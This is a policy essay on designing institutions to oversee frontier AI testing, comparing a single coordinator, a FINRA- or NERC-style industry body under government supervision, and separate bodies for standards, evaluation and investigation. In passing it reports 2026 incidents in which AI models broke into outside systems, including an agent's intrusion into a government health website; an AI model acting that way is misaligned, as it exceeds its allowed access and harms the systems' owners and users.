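A group may know that its rules have stopped working and still be unable to change them. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, found this pattern in West German federalism and in the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. The Community kept food prices high to protect farmers' incomes. Farmers produced huge surpluses, which taxpayers paid to buy, store and dispose of. Germany had insisted on the high prices, but by the time it understood the cost, changing the policy required unanimous agreement.

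Unanimity is harmless when a group first forms, because nobody joins unless joint action looks better than acting alone. Once common rules exist, however, they stay in place unless every member agrees to change them, so a single member that likes the old rules can block a change everyone else wants. The members could switch to majority voting, but each values its own veto, so they keep the unanimity rule.

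Suppose every member of an AI testing group must approve changes to a common test. New models soon pass the old test easily, and only a harder one would show which are dangerous. A company whose model does well on the old test has good reason to reject the harder one. If the members have also given up the right to run their own tests, none of them can use the harder test alone.

Besides unanimity, Scharpf's trap requires that leaving the group is difficult, no member is strong enough to lead the rest, and members bargain for their own advantage instead of looking for a common solution. Voluntary AI testing doesn't meet these conditions, because a company that dislikes a new test can leave. Such a group is more likely to lose members, or to soften its tests to keep them, than to become deadlocked. A law that made membership compulsory but kept the vetoes would create the trap.

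Majority voting would also let the group replace the outdated test, so this argument doesn't show that the group needs a single coordinator. Nor is a coordinator sufficient, because if the coordinator's board has to be unanimous, the group can hold a director responsible but will still be using the outdated test.

### Who wants a single body for AI

Calls for a central authority grew after AI models broke into outside systems in 2026. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee models capable of cyberattacks. According to CNA, it would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first. Yann LeCun,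 who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. That view is compatible with common standards, which aviation and other industries use to prevent such failures.

Australia has proposed a national regulator. The government announced it on 10 November 2026, the same day that it released a review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties for frontier companies:

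- maintain security controls throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

The regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", while the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. So even this plan involves two bodies, and if they missed a danger, they could disagree about which was at fault. The government announced the plan without a draft law and has yet to decide which companies the law will cover, what an independent evaluation must include and how large the penalties will be.

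### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the nearest working example of a single coordinator. It oversees general-purpose models for the whole EU. Developers must notify it when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models. Developers who have signed the EU's code of practice also send it their safety framework and, by the time of release, a report on each such model's evaluations. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

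The Office can investigate developers and demand information from them. A breach can lead to fines, orders to correct the fault, and restriction or withdrawal of the model. A Scientific Panel of independent experts can send the Office formal alerts about risks, and a board of national representatives advises on how to apply the Act, but the Commission makes the decisions.

National authorities generally supervise high-risk AI systems, such as those that courts or schools use, but the AI Office takes over when the same company makes both the system and the underlying model. If a start-up builds a legal assistant on another company's model, responsibility remains split between the Office and a national authority.

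Enforcement is still at an early stage. The Act allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, largely because the technical standards were late. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

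Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Office has the resources for its job. It had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and many worked in units with other tasks, such as promoting robotics. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. Senior technical staff at the Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. The British institute has priority access to national supercomputers, but the AI Act does not make clear where the Office should get its computing power.

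The AI Office has a forum by Bovens's definition, because the Commission answers to the European Parliament. Parliament's ultimate sanction is to dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, which it is very unlikely to do over one missed capability. Questions and bad publicity are more realistic consequences.

### The American centre and the case for independence

A single body is also a single target for political pressure. The US testing centre CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), shows the danger. In November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre had an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. In April, one director lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months.

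The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

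If CAISSI were the only tester and published nothing, the public would have only the companies' own claims. METR and foreign institutes can now still publish what they find. This is a good reason to keep some testing outside the control of any coordinator, even a well-designed one.

Supporters of a single body can reply that CAISSI's troubles show that such a body needs independence guaranteed by law. A statute could give the director a fixed term, require the centre to publish its results and ban private instructions from the White House. Those rules would address the turnover, the lack of published results and the informal reporting. They would not raise the budget, which depends on Congress, and they would not give the centre access to models unless the law also compelled companies to provide it. The AI Office still struggles to hire despite its firm legal basis and compulsory powers.

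Independence can also leave an overseer less informed. Thompson noted that overseers often learn about an organisation's weaknesses from long experience inside it and from friends who still work there. Testers who kept their distance from AI companies would be harder to influence, but they might also hear less about faults.

An independent centre would still need a body to answer to. The findings of Clinton and colleagues suggest that if it answered to a dozen congressional committees, the White House could regain much of its influence. A law that named one committee in each chamber would make it clearer whom the centre answers to. CAISSI's record is a strong argument against a coordinator that depends on the goodwill of the government of the day. It doesn't prove that a statute would have protected the centre, since an administration can also weaken an agency by leaving posts empty or requesting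 less money for it.

### Responsibility without power

A government can make one body responsible for AI testing without giving it the means to do the job. Britain's institute depends on American companies for early access to their models, and the Trump administration had blocked them from providing it. CNA reported that the administration lifted the block in October 2026. Until then, defining the institute's duties more clearly could not have got it those models early. The AI Office can penalise a company that refuses to cooperate, but it needs national authorities for any use of physical force.

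The West German federal government had a similar problem on a larger scale, because it could not carry out the national policies it wanted without the consent of the states. Scharpf showed that it often gave them money and concessions in return for that consent. Its share of public revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983, while its responsibilities did not shrink. A weak AI coordinator could similarly offer companies easier tests, or promise to delay bad results, in return for their cooperation.

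The people who know about a defect may not be the ones with the power to fix it. Naming a coordinator that lacks this power can make matters worse. Thompson described a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" for a failure and suffers little for it, and the search for the people who made the mistakes stops. The director of such a coordinator could easily do the same, and a company that had withheld its model might escape attention.

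A founding agreement can reduce this risk by matching the coordinator's duties to its powers. For each main decision (what to test, what access to grant, what to publish and who must fix a fault), the agreement should state whether the coordinator can decide alone and who can refuse. If a company can refuse access, the coordinator should have to publish the refusal, and the company should have to explain it to the same forum.

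## The case for an industry body under government supervision

A coordinator that can only publish a company's refusal has little power over that company. A law could give a government agency stronger powers, but the agency would need many people who understand frontier models, at salaries that governments rarely pay. One way round this problem is a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. A government agency acts as its supervisor, approves the rules and can overrule the SRO. American stockbrokers and power companies already work under such bodies.

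Supporters want an industry body for AI mainly because of competition. A company that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later and may lose customers to a less careful rival. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives two examples. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in making a promise that its competitors would not make, and OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. If the same rule binds every company, none loses business by following it. The companies also know more than outsiders about how they train and test models, so Thomas wants their experts to help write the rules.

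### How FINRA regulates brokers

Most of the AI proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA because they can't trade securities for the public without joining. According to Thomas, FINRA has a budget of $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees and almost as large as the SEC's.

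Industry representatives sit on FINRA's board but do not have a majority. In September 2024 the board had 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and FINRA's chief executive. The number of public seats can change, and FINRA has also described a board with 11, but its by-laws (*Composition and Qualifications of the Board*) require public governors to outnumber industry ones. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm. Three of the industry seats are reserved for large firms, one for a mid-size firm and three for small firms, so that the biggest members can't take them all.

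FINRA's staff draft rules with advice from committees of people who work at member firms. A major change goes out for public comment and then needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC can also add to or delete from FINRA's rules, so the industry can't avoid a rule by declining to write it.

Suppose FINRA's examiners find that a firm let a salesman with a long record of complaints advise elderly clients without supervision. They can demand the firm's files and bring a case before a FINRA hearing panel. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, or order it to repay clients. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. If FINRA ignores the problem, the SEC can bring its own case.

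### Grid rules before and after the 2003 blackout

Electricity is a better test of what supervision adds, because the same organisation wrote rules for the North American grid first without legal force and then with it. Utilities founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a large blackout in the north-east in 1965. NERC's engineers wrote operating policies and the utilities promised to follow them, but NERC could not fine a utility that broke them.

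On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The alarm software in its control room had failed, and the operators did not realise this for more than an hour. The outages spread, and about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and the organisation coordinating its region had violated several of NERC's policies. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. NERC had backed a law to do this since the late 1990s, but Congress had not passed one.

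The Energy Policy Act of 2005 let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) choose one organisation to write and enforce binding standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout. NERC and its regional partners now audit companies and can fine them, subject to FERC's review. The law allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the previous year.

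### How NERC makes a standard

A new standard starts with a written request, which may come from a company, NERC's staff or FERC. A drafting team, mostly industry engineers, writes the text and publishes it for comment. Companies and other interested parties then vote in ten groups, which range from owners of transmission lines to small electricity users. The draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote, and if it falls short the team revises it and puts it to another vote. NERC's board, whose trustees are independent of the industry, then adopts the standard and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back.

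NERC also has a Reliability and Security Technical Committee, which brings together technical experts from the industry and can warn the board directly about new risks. Engineers can therefore reach the board without going through their own managers. But the committee can't turn a warning into a binding rule by itself.

The time this takes varies from months to years. In April 2013 gunmen damaged transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. FERC ordered a physical security standard in March 2014 and gave NERC 90 days. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. By contrast, FERC ordered a standard on cyber risks from suppliers in July 2016, and it became enforceable only in October 2020.

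A binding standard for cold weather took even longer. After power plants froze in Texas and neighbouring states in February 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. NERC began work on a binding standard only after another cold spell in 2018. In February 2021 plants and gas supplies froze again, more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. The first binding cold-weather standard took effect in April 2023.

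FERC could have ordered a standard in 2011, but a supervisor's powers help only if it uses them. FERC's powers are also weaker than the SEC's. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter but can't impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. NERC's board can partly remedy this by stepping in when ballots fail on a standard that FERC has ordered, as it did in 2024 over rules for solar and wind plants.

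### Whether the grid became more reliable

North America has not had another cascading blackout as large as the one in 2003. Outages from trees growing into major transmission lines have also become rare since NERC's vegetation standard became binding. The drop in tree-related outages is the clearest evidence for enforcement, because companies had known about the danger for decades and some still did not trim their trees under the voluntary policy. Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar (2009) found no decline in the frequency of large American blackouts between 1984 and 2006, when the rules were still voluntary.

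It is harder to show that binding standards made the whole grid more reliable. Large blackouts are too rare for a simple comparison before and after 2007, and grid operators gained better sensors and software during the same years. Most household power cuts start on local lines, which NERC's standards do not cover. The Texas disaster also happened after the standards became binding.

Legal force seems to have helped most where NERC already knew what companies should do. It did less to produce rules for a danger that the industry had not yet accepted as urgent. An AI body would face more of this second problem, since its rules would need to keep up with new models.

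### The AI proposals of 2026

In April, Thomas proposed that Congress create a supervising agency and require every large frontier developer to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The Frontier Model Forum could become that SRO. In his example, a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to pass further tests before release. A developer that released the model without passing them could face a fine and a suspension of the model.

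Google adopted the idea in June and called it a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes that each developer publish its own safety framework and that an outside auditor check every year whether the developer has followed it. Developers could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Audits against common technical standards would come later, so until then a company could pass by following a weak framework. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

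On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, set out a plan that put more weight on testing the models themselves. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed that developers voluntarily share a model with a new standards body for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write tests that developers had not seen. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

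Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. But the essay sets no date for making the voluntary tests compulsory and doesn't specify who would judge whether they were ready. In Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a clear plan for making the tests mandatory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

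The plan soon reached the White House. Kahn relayed a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body under the SEC. Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess's *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk had stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator by taking their concerns to President Trump. Musk had called Hassabis's proposal "a good starting point for discussions" in July.

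### What Thomas would build and what the companies plan

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, which was itself modelled on FINRA. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, as Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but the stalled order had left them without a supervisor.

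The fullest account of the plan is 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should keep their earlier safety promises. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the government's testing centre, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI). Meta and many open-source developers would be outside the first round of evaluations, though their models could come under the standards later.

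By then Thomas had published a more detailed design, which differs from the companies' plan on almost every point that they have made public.

| Feature | Thomas's design (July) | The companies' plan (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A federal agency built around CAISI | None |
| Membership | Compulsory above a set threshold | Undecided |
| Board | Elected industry governors and a majority of independents | Composition not announced |
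| Company safety officers | A standing committee across companies | Not announced |
| Funding | A levy on suppliers of computing power | Not announced |
| Testing | The SRO's own staff test models and audit developers | Undecided |
| Sanctions | Extra tests and monitoring from the SRO; fines and suspensions from the agency | Not announced |

In April, Thomas proposed giving each member company a seat on the board. With a dozen members, the board would need 26 or 27 people for independents to outnumber industry governors by two or three. By July, he wanted the companies to elect a smaller number of industry governors instead. A candidate would need votes from several companies, which would make it harder for one company to push a rule that mainly hurts its rivals.

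Under his plan, each developer would also name safety officers, who would form a committee modelled on NERC's. Like NERC's engineers, the committee could warn the board directly. The SRO could license the officers who sign off on tests. An officer who signed a false report could then lose the licence, and one who left after a dispute could keep the licence and use it at another employer.

The levy is meant to weaken the companies' influence over the budget. If three developers each paid a third of the SRO's costs, any of them could threaten to withdraw that share. Thomas would instead charge the firms that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set upper and lower limits on the rate. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that price, 100 engineers would cost ten times CAISI's annual budget.

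The companies had not announced the Authority's launch by 5 December, and the White House accord creates no joint body that could take its place. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits and tests before release, but Tam's *United States* reports that none had become law by late November. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. On 4 December he backed a set of AI principles launched by King Charles III, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that the principles were not meant to shape a regulatory system.

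### Capture by the largest members

Critics say FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which examined FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, while SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it isn't neutral, but it based its count on public records.

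Thomas replies that companies want the regulator to examine their rivals. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one of them should gain from strict enforcement. An AI body would also have perhaps a dozen members, so outsiders could more easily watch them all.

This works less well when all the members want the same thing. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which made trading more profitable for the dealers and more expensive for investors. The dealers were rivals, but none had much reason to complain, and FINRA's predecessor did not stop them. After the outside researchers exposed the practice, the SEC required that regulator to give the public more seats on its board. AI companies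 disagree about a lot, but they might all prefer a 30-day review to a 90-day one.

### Whom the independent governors serve

A public majority helps only if the public governors think differently from the industry. *FINRA Governance Review*, by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, argues that governors who share the industry's outlook provide only "a veneer of investor protection". Existing governors choose new public governors from a nominating committee's list. The by-laws allow that committee to have equal numbers of public and industry members, in which case one public member who sides with the industry gives the industry a majority. FINRA's board has also chosen an industry governor, Scott Curtis, as its chair. He is chief operating officer of the large brokerage Raymond James, and FINRA (2026) reported his re-election in July.

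Thomas would require a majority of independents on the nominating committee. Each candidate would then need the support of most industry governors and, separately, of most independent ones. This would keep out candidates whom only the companies like, but it would also let the companies block those they consider too strict. After several rounds of appointments, the remaining independents may be those the industry is comfortable with. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor could veto a candidate but couldn't propose a stricter one. Letting the supervisor fill some seats would help, but it would also increase political influence.

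Suitable people are also scarce. 李 reported that the working group's list of possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though the group had not approached everyone on the list. Both know the subject well, but METR relies on the companies for access to their models, and Christiano's board seat formally ties him to one of them. Thomas doesn't think governors need to be eminent scientists. He would rather have people with good judgement who are used to challenging management, which would widen the choice.

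### Limits on private power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine in US constitutional law, Congress can let a private body help regulate an industry only if a public agency keeps control. Expulsion from FINRA can end a brokerage's business. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have similar power.

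The supervisor Thomas proposes would therefore approve every rule, hear appeals and bring its own cases. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that such close supervision undermines the reason for having an SRO. Its example is the SEC. In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges to govern themselves, with the SEC to step in if needed. This left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over rules and discipline. More supervision means more approvals and appeals, so an industry body may end up almost as slow as an agency. Cato would divide the work among several specialised bodies and leave decisions such as blocking a model to the government.

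A different constitutional objection would be harder to fix. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that people who enforce federal law must be officers appointed as the Constitution requires, which usually involves the president and the Senate. FINRA's officials are not appointed this way. Thomas wants the SRO partly because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but couldn't dismiss a private board. Morgan argues that this independence makes the arrangement unlawful. If the courts agreed, FINRA would also have to change. Appointing the governors as federal officers would answer the objection but expose them to the political pressure that Thomas wants to avoid.

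### Rivals who agree on rules

Antitrust law is a problem because an SRO asks competitors to act together. A common safety test may be lawful, but an agreement to delay new models could keep prices high or shut out smaller firms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

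Two Supreme Court cases show why supervision matters. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas firms, without giving the firms a hearing or a reason. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and the Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the exchange's members had fixed their commission rates, which antitrust law normally forbids. The Court ruled for the exchange because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates and the SEC had actively used it.

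The Standards Authority would be closer to the exchange in *Silver*. If it refused to certify a small developer's auditor, no agency would review the refusal, and the developer could sue. The founders might then avoid any rule that hurts a competitor, including many useful ones. Thomas wants Congress to pass an exemption for safety work. Until then, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial cooperation for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust claims. CAISI would approve the group's testing guidelines, and the government could buy AI only from companies that followed them.

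### What remains without a supervisor

The Authority could still do useful work on its own. Common tests would make results easier to compare, and a shared format for incident reports would help companies notice when they have made the same mistake. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all followed the rules, those rules would cover several of the world's most capable models.

But participation would be voluntary. A company that disliked a finding could leave, and Meta or xAI need never join, so careful companies could still lose customers to less careful ones. Expulsion would do some damage to a developer's reputation, but the developer could still sell its models. Outside the Authority, a company or critic who thought a decision unfair could appeal only to the courts. The founders would also lose a strong reason to write demanding rules, since no agency could write stricter ones if they failed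 to.

NERC was in this position before 2005. It had expert members and sensible policies, but FirstEnergy broke several of those policies without penalty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, is a more hopeful precedent. It inspects plants without a government supervisor and is widely respected, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission separately regulates the same plants and can close them. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner replaced senior managers only after the commission shut it in 1987. No federal agency has comparable power over AI models.

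Starting without a supervisor might still be worthwhile if one comes later. According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took a larger part. Because of its years of voluntary work, NERC had standards ready when Congress made them binding. But Congress did so almost 40 years after NERC was founded, and only after 50 million people had lost power.

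## The case for separate bodies for standards, testing and investigation

An industry body that writes the tests, certifies the auditors and judges the results is checking its own work. A government supervisor can correct some of the body's decisions, but only after it has made them. Another group of reformers would therefore give these jobs to different people. In their view, which functions each oversight body combines matters more than how many bodies there are. A single institute can keep two functions apart if different people do the work and neither group controls the other. Dividing the functions among three institutes achieves little separation if one company pays them all and can drop any of them.

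Like committee members who review their own decisions, a tester whose mistake contributed to an incident has a reason to blame something else, such as the model. A company that pays for a test also usually wants to pass it.

### Different money for standards, tools and tests

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) responded to Hassabis's plan for a body modelled on FINRA in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. The three argued that choosing the institutional form was the easy part. They would split the work into three functions and fund each differently.

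Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and a developer could gain a great deal from a slightly lower threshold, so only neutral funders outside the industry should pay for them. Companies would instead pay for shared testing tools that make evaluators' results comparable, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations, such as the research organisation RAND, which has experience with classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which knows about civil rights. Together they could coordinate the evaluators that already exist in governments, universities and non-profits.

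The line between standards and tools is less clear in practice. If the shared software gives a model ten attempts at a task instead of a hundred, testers may miss a dangerous ability. Someone independent of the companies would have to approve such settings. Nguyen and colleagues also don't name a source for the non-industry money, and neither philanthropy nor the American testing centre's small budget looks large enough.

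Their plan would also tie funding to access. Each company would sign an agreement lasting several years that covered both its payments and access to its models, including those it uses only internally. A company that stopped sharing its unreleased models because it disliked a finding would break the same agreement that made it a funder, so it could not quietly withdraw access and still take credit for paying. The weakness is that a company could refuse to sign, or leave when the agreement expired.

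A body that can examine every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues would let a small group with security clearance use government intelligence to improve the tests, without letting the government write them. The public would see ratings, the company would receive confidential findings, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified.

### Who hires the evaluator

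Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison. A bank that wanted to sell a package of mortgages paid an agency to rate it. If the agency would not award the top rating, AAA, the bank could try another. Agencies therefore had a reason to be lenient, and they gave AAA ratings to securities backed by risky loans. They also used models that underestimated how many mortgages could fail together, so a different payer would not have prevented every error.

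AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators too. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic partnered with the consultancy Accenture to provide them. The White House accord also leaves each company to hire its own auditor. Accenture may do rigorous work, but it knows that Anthropic could hire another firm.

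Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make companies pay into a common fund, which would choose the evaluator. One of their models is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The PCAOB inspects samples of auditors' work. Listed companies and brokers must pay fees to support it, and the SEC approves its budget. This precedent supports only part of the plan, because the fees pay for the overseer, while listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

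Drug regulation is a closer match. Since 1992, American pharmaceutical companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and they can't take a drug to a rival agency. But even compulsory fees give the payers some influence, because Congress renews the drug fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated performance goals with the industry.

A voluntary fund would be easier to set up. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on the company for more funding.

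The two AI plans disagree about what industry money should fund. Nguyen and colleagues would use none of it for specifications. Kalkar and colleagues would spend some of the companies' fees on reusable test methods and evaluator training, with rules to stop the companies from controlling that work. The second approach is easier to finance, but it depends heavily on those rules.

### One evaluation, from fee to finding

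Kalkar and colleagues' design centres on a designation body, which decides who qualifies as an independent verification organisation (IVO) and checks that each one keeps up its standards. The body runs no evaluations itself, because it would then be judging its own competitors. The fund is part of this body but has separate governors, and neither the companies nor the IVOs have a say in running it.

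Suppose a company sells an AI tutor for schools, built on another developer's frontier model, and a law requires independent verification of such products. The company pays a fee in advance, scaled to the work the evaluation will take. The fund invites bids from IVOs whose designation covers AI in education. Each designation covers particular kinds of work, so an IVO designated only for computer security could not bid.

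Each bid is a plan that specifies the version of the tutor, the pupils who will use it, the questions to answer, the methods and the evidence required. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules first rejects bids that fall short on expertise, methods or security, then compares prices among the rest. The tutor company can object that an evaluator has a conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a friendlier one. If no IVO has all the skills, a consortium can bid, as long as one lead organisation remains accountable for the whole evaluation.

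The designation body checks that the winning evaluator's requests for information are proportionate and that its staff can keep secrets. The evaluator then asks the tutor company for complaint records, and the developer of the underlying model for test results and details of its safeguards. If the developer refuses, it must propose an alternative. If the two still disagree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. If some information never arrives, the evaluator can report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company can't pass by withholding records that would have shown a fault.

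The fund pays the evaluator as it completes each agreed stage of the work, whatever the result. It pays no bonus for each fault found, since that would encourage evaluators to exaggerate minor problems. The company can fix a fault or dispute it. The evaluator retests any repair, and a separate panel of IVOs handles technical disputes at the fund's expense. Unresolved disagreements stay in the record.

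The company and the designation body receive the full report. A school learns how the tutor performs in its setting but does not receive the model developer's trade secrets. The public gets a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. That result applies only to the version and use specified in the plan, so a new version needs another assessment.

Months later, the designation body may examine the IVO's work. It reviews randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that have attracted credible complaints. If a conclusion lacks support, the IVO must redo the analysis at its own cost. After serious or repeated failures, the IVO receives no new assignments and can lose its designation.

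The random checks are a particular strength because evaluators can't know which reports will be reopened. The design is only a proposal, and many of the bodies it needs do not exist. Kalkar and colleagues belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and similar organisations, and a compulsory fund would give evaluators more work. Their list of bodies has no incident investigator, although the fund would keep a reserve that could pay for incident response.

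### What the laws require

American states have begun to recognise independent verifiers, but most of the new laws do not make anyone use them.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Is verification compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A state agency designates IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers undergo a yearly outside audit for catastrophic risk | Yes, from 2028 |
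| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A pilot scheme approves up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state standards | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs to assess the largest developers every six months | Yes, if it becomes law |

California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. IVOs need a designation by 2028, but developers don't have to hire one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut gives companies an incentive to seek verification by letting them use a successful one as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

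Illinois has the strongest duty but leaves out much of what Kalkar and colleagues recommend. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the law doesn't specify an authority to designate them. The federal bill would provide a licensing authority within the Commerce Department. However, it would also have the government's testing centre, which is part of the same department, develop evaluation standards. One department would then write the standards and license the people who apply them.

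### A research institute that industry and government both fund

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has kept similar functions apart for more than 40 years. A 1977 law required American vehicle makers to test the health effects of emissions. HEI's then president, Greenbaum, recalled in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022) that the makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a poor relationship and that each side produced science to defend its own position. The two sides launched HEI together in 1980, and each typically pays half of its budget.

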